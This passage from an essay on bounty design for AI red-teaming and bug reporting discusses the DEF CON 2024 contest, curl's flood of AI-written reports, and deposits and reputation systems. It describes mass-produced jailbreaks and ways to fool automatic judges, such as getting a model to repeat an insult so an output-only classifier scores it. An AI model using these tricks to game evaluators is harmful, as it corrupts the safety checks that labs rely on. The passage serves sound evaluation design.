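The novelty score also measured differences in content more than in technique. It was nearly the same for every tactic, between about 0.33 and 0.43. A red teamer could therefore raise it by using a familiar trick to get an insult about a new subject, which is the kind of duplicate a lab would want to discourage.

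### Fooling an automatic judge

An automatic judge lets a lab score thousands of attempts cheaply, but people can keep trying until it makes a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 1% of harmless outputs, someone who submits 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one false success. Requiring a second judge with the same error rate to agree would reduce that chance to about 3% if the two made unrelated mistakes. In practice, two models may well wrongly accept the same output.

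People can also exploit what the judge can't see. If a classifier reads only the output, a red teamer could ask the model to repeat an insult word for word and score highly without revealing much about the model. A validator who reads the whole conversation would notice. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that the judges at the 2024 DEF CON contest tried automated scoring without human ratings and found it more confusing than useful. They think the most valuable improvement would be to let participants label the outputs themselves. The judges would then have to check those labels, because red teamers judging their own work have a reason to be generous.

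### Mass-produced jailbreaks at DEF CON

The DEF CON judges also had to change their prices during the contest. They meant to pay for gaps in the OLMo model's documentation, but many of the 495 participants submitted single prompts that had produced one bad answer. As the organizers pointed out, if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, anyone can find a failure in about 100 tries. At one try a minute, someone paid $50 per failure would earn $30 an hour while discovering almost nothing.

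According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, the judges raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 after half a day and added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt. They reviewed every earlier report again under the new rules and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. They then excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier because people could mass-produce them, but applied the exclusion only to later reports. A lab that has to change its rules partway through could likewise apply more generous terms to earlier work and new restrictions only to later work.

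The lower, $50 tier did some good too. One security engineer submitted a series of single-prompt jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges first rejected them, and again when the judges stopped accepting jailbreaks in that tier. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer produced more systematic evidence and earned $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer wouldn't have continued without the early $50 payments.

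A higher standard can also lead people to submit near-copies. The grand-prize winner reached the required 20 prompts by reusing several earlier ones with different invented laws, according to the account CSET published. Here the repetition was useful because it showed the flaw didn't depend on one invented law. But prompts the claimant picks are weak evidence of how often a model fails in general. The judges could learn more by writing some of the variations themselves.

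The judges spot-checked reports and found some whose claims didn't match their own data. The contest software recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't make a flaw look more common by hiding failed attempts. A lab that lets people work in private and submit only their successes lacks this protection.

### Inflated severity and AI-written reports

Hunters also have a reason to exaggerate how serious a finding is. Under HackerOne's suggested rewards, a hunter could earn another $4,800 by calling a low-severity finding critical. Even if reviewers accept only one such claim in 20, exaggerating adds $240 on average, more than the honest reward of $200.

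Bounties for ordinary software show how people inflate severity at scale. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, and has written about its security reports in *The pressure* and earlier posts. He complains that many people twist whatever they find into a critical vulnerability, though the last flaw the project rated high severity dates from October 2023. LWN, a news site about open-source software, quotes a similar complaint that "every report is labeled critical."

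curl's bounty worked well at first. It began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. More than 15% of reports turned out to be real. In 2025, as AI-written reports poured in, that share fell below 5%. The reviewers then had to read more than 20 reports to find one real flaw, compared with fewer than seven before.

AI makes it profitable to submit reports that have little chance of earning a bounty. If a report costs $2 to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $1,150, its author makes about $9.50 on average, while a volunteer may spend hours disproving it. Stenberg first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans didn't work well either, because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl stopped paying at the end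 of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's conclusion that bounties gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems.

The quality of reports soon recovered. curl began accepting reports through HackerOne again on March 1, still without rewards. By April, it was receiving about twice as many as in 2025, and low-quality AI reports were no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15% or 16%, even though nearly every report showed signs of AI use, according to daily.dev's summary of the post.

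It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from removing the money. When asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, said that the project had changed nothing and the tools had improved. Bounties alone also don't explain curl's trouble, since Ruby, Node and Rails kept paying them and saw no comparable flood of reports in 2025, according to HackerOne's figures.

But some paid programs still received many bad reports after the tools improved. Submissions to Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for a similar reason. Most likely, better tools improved the work of people who wanted to find real flaws, while rewards kept attracting people who sent in whatever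 a chatbot produced.

Google's experience is similar. In March, it warned about a surge of AI-generated reports that included imaginary bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions weren't valid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and directed researchers to other programs, including one that pays for security improvements (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Paying for a repair instead of a report makes padding harder because the company can test whether the repair works. Labs can't easily do this for jailbreaks, which often have no simple fix.

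Good reports can overwhelm reviewers too. By mid-2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. According to the company blog Pinggy, curl planned to accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3. HackerOne had already paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which once funded curl's rewards, because AI was producing reports faster than projects could assess and fix them (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). A lab planning a bounty should therefore budget for reviewers as well as rewards, because if reviewers are the bottleneck, a higher reward mostly makes the queue longer.

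### Writing for the reviewer or the clock

Labelers can game a reviewer's approval in much the same way. Suppose a labeler spends 20 minutes comparing two answers and writing a critique, and a reviewer has two minutes to approve it. The reviewer can see whether the critique is long, confident and mentions every item in the rubric, but has no time to check whether it is right. The labeler therefore has reason to put those features ahead of accuracy, and a chatbot can write a critique that has them in seconds.

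The reviewer could instead use the same time to redo one task in ten from scratch. If a quick look at every task catches 30% of careless critiques, and a full check catches 90% of those in the tasks it covers, then full checks catch only 9% overall. Quick looks are therefore better at first, but they may catch almost nothing once labelers learn what reviewers look for. Full checks are harder to game because the only reliable way to pass one is to do the work. Reviewers should also judge the two answers before reading the labeler's verdict, so that a confident critique doesn't sway them.

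Workers can also game target times by working unpaid hours without reporting them, as one did at Mercor, which may make the next target too short as well. The vendor could get better estimates by timing a small group of people who know that going over the target won't affect their pay or future work.

### Quality floors and distinct weaknesses

When the bonus is set by multiplying harm by novelty, an almost harmless output can earn more than a clearly harmful one. An output with a harm score of 0.2 and a novelty score of 0.9 earns 18% of the bonus, while one with scores of 0.5 and 0.35 earns 17.5%. A quality floor that requires a harm score of at least 0.5 fixes this, because the first output then earns nothing.

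The floor may discourage beginners, who could work for hours without reaching it. The security engineer at DEF CON needed some early success to keep going. McGregor and colleagues suggest recognizing single examples but limiting how many each person can claim. With a cap of three $50 payments, for instance, a person could earn at most $150 from mass-produced jailbreaks.

A lab can also pay for each distinct weakness instead of each working prompt, but it is hard to decide where one weakness ends and another begins. The DEF CON organizers handled this by paying for changes to the documentation, so another report of a flaw they had already disclosed would earn nothing. But a developer can also use one broad disclaimer to avoid paying for many later findings. After a participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, the judges added a warning against relying on it for that purpose. The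 warning may have been right, but it also reduced the number of findings that later participants could be paid for.

When a lab can't easily tell whether a report shows a new weakness or a variation of a known one, it could pay less for each successive example instead of deciding. If the first earns $1,000 and each later one earns half as much as the one before, the total stays below $2,000 however many examples people submit. Red teamers would still have a reason to show that an attack works in a few different settings, which helps the lab judge how general it is. The lab would have to apply the declining rate to everyone's reports together, because otherwise friends could split the variations among themselves and each collect the higher early payments.

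### Deposits, reputation and appeals

A refundable deposit makes bad reports costly to send. Suppose a hunter pays a deposit D, which the lab keeps if the report is invalid. If the report has probability v of being valid and earning a bounty B, and costs c to produce, sending it pays on average only if

v × B − (1 − v) × D > c

With a $1,150 bounty and a report that costs $2 to generate, a $10 deposit would deter someone whose reports are valid 1% of the time. Someone who is right 15% of the time forfeits about $8.50 per report on average but still expects a large profit. Deterring people who are right 5% of the time, like curl's average reporter in 2025, would take a deposit of nearly $60, which could keep out a talented student or a hunter in a poor country.

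Stenberg considered an entry fee for curl but decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away. Deposits also require hunters to trust the lab not to reject valid reports, since a rejection would lose them money as well as time. Limiting how many reports each person can have open has a similar effect without any payment, because a careless report takes a place that a better one could have used.

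Reputation systems give good hunters more access and bad ones less. Bugcrowd filters submissions by a hunter's past success, and McGregor and colleagues say that in a commercial setting they would have blocked people whose claims contradicted their own data. But HackerOne's reputation system wasn't enough to protect curl. Bans work better if new accounts start with few privileges. Google's bounty programs attracted good newcomers in 2024, so a lab that ignores unknown people would lose some of its best findings. It could let newcomers submit one report at a time and raise the limit after the first valid one.

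Banning AI is a poor substitute for either, because people can hide their use of it and some AI-assisted reports are good. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says that even as curl ended its bounty, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Reviewers care whether the flaw is real, and a working demonstration is better evidence of that than a hunter's promise not to have used AI.

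To make gaming harder, a lab can keep its exact test questions secret while still explaining what counts as a weakness. If a hunter submits a supposedly universal jailbreak that works on ten published questions, for example, the lab can try it on five unpublished ones, where a prompt tuned to the published list will probably fail. Participants still need to know what an acceptable report looks like. The DEF CON organizers deliberately gave little direction, hoping for creative submissions, but many participants couldn't tell what would be accepted. The judges effectively had to run a help desk, and McGregor and colleagues later recommended a public board of successful reports, perhaps with unsuccessful ones too.

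Some outputs are hard to judge even under clear rules. Whether an output is harmful can depend on what the user intends to do with it or which country they live in, and the DEF CON judges sometimes had to consult legal experts. Participants could appeal to a body of organizers separate from the judges. Volunteers helped participants explain their findings, which also improved the reports, as the security engineer's success shows.

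Human review of this kind is expensive. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the contest's 200 reports to a scientific paper that needs peer review. The judges rejected most reports after a quick first check and reviewed only the rest in detail. An open program that receives thousands of AI-written reports would also receive AI-written appeals. It could limit free appeals to people with at least one valid finding and ask everyone else for a small deposit, refundable if their appeal succeeds.
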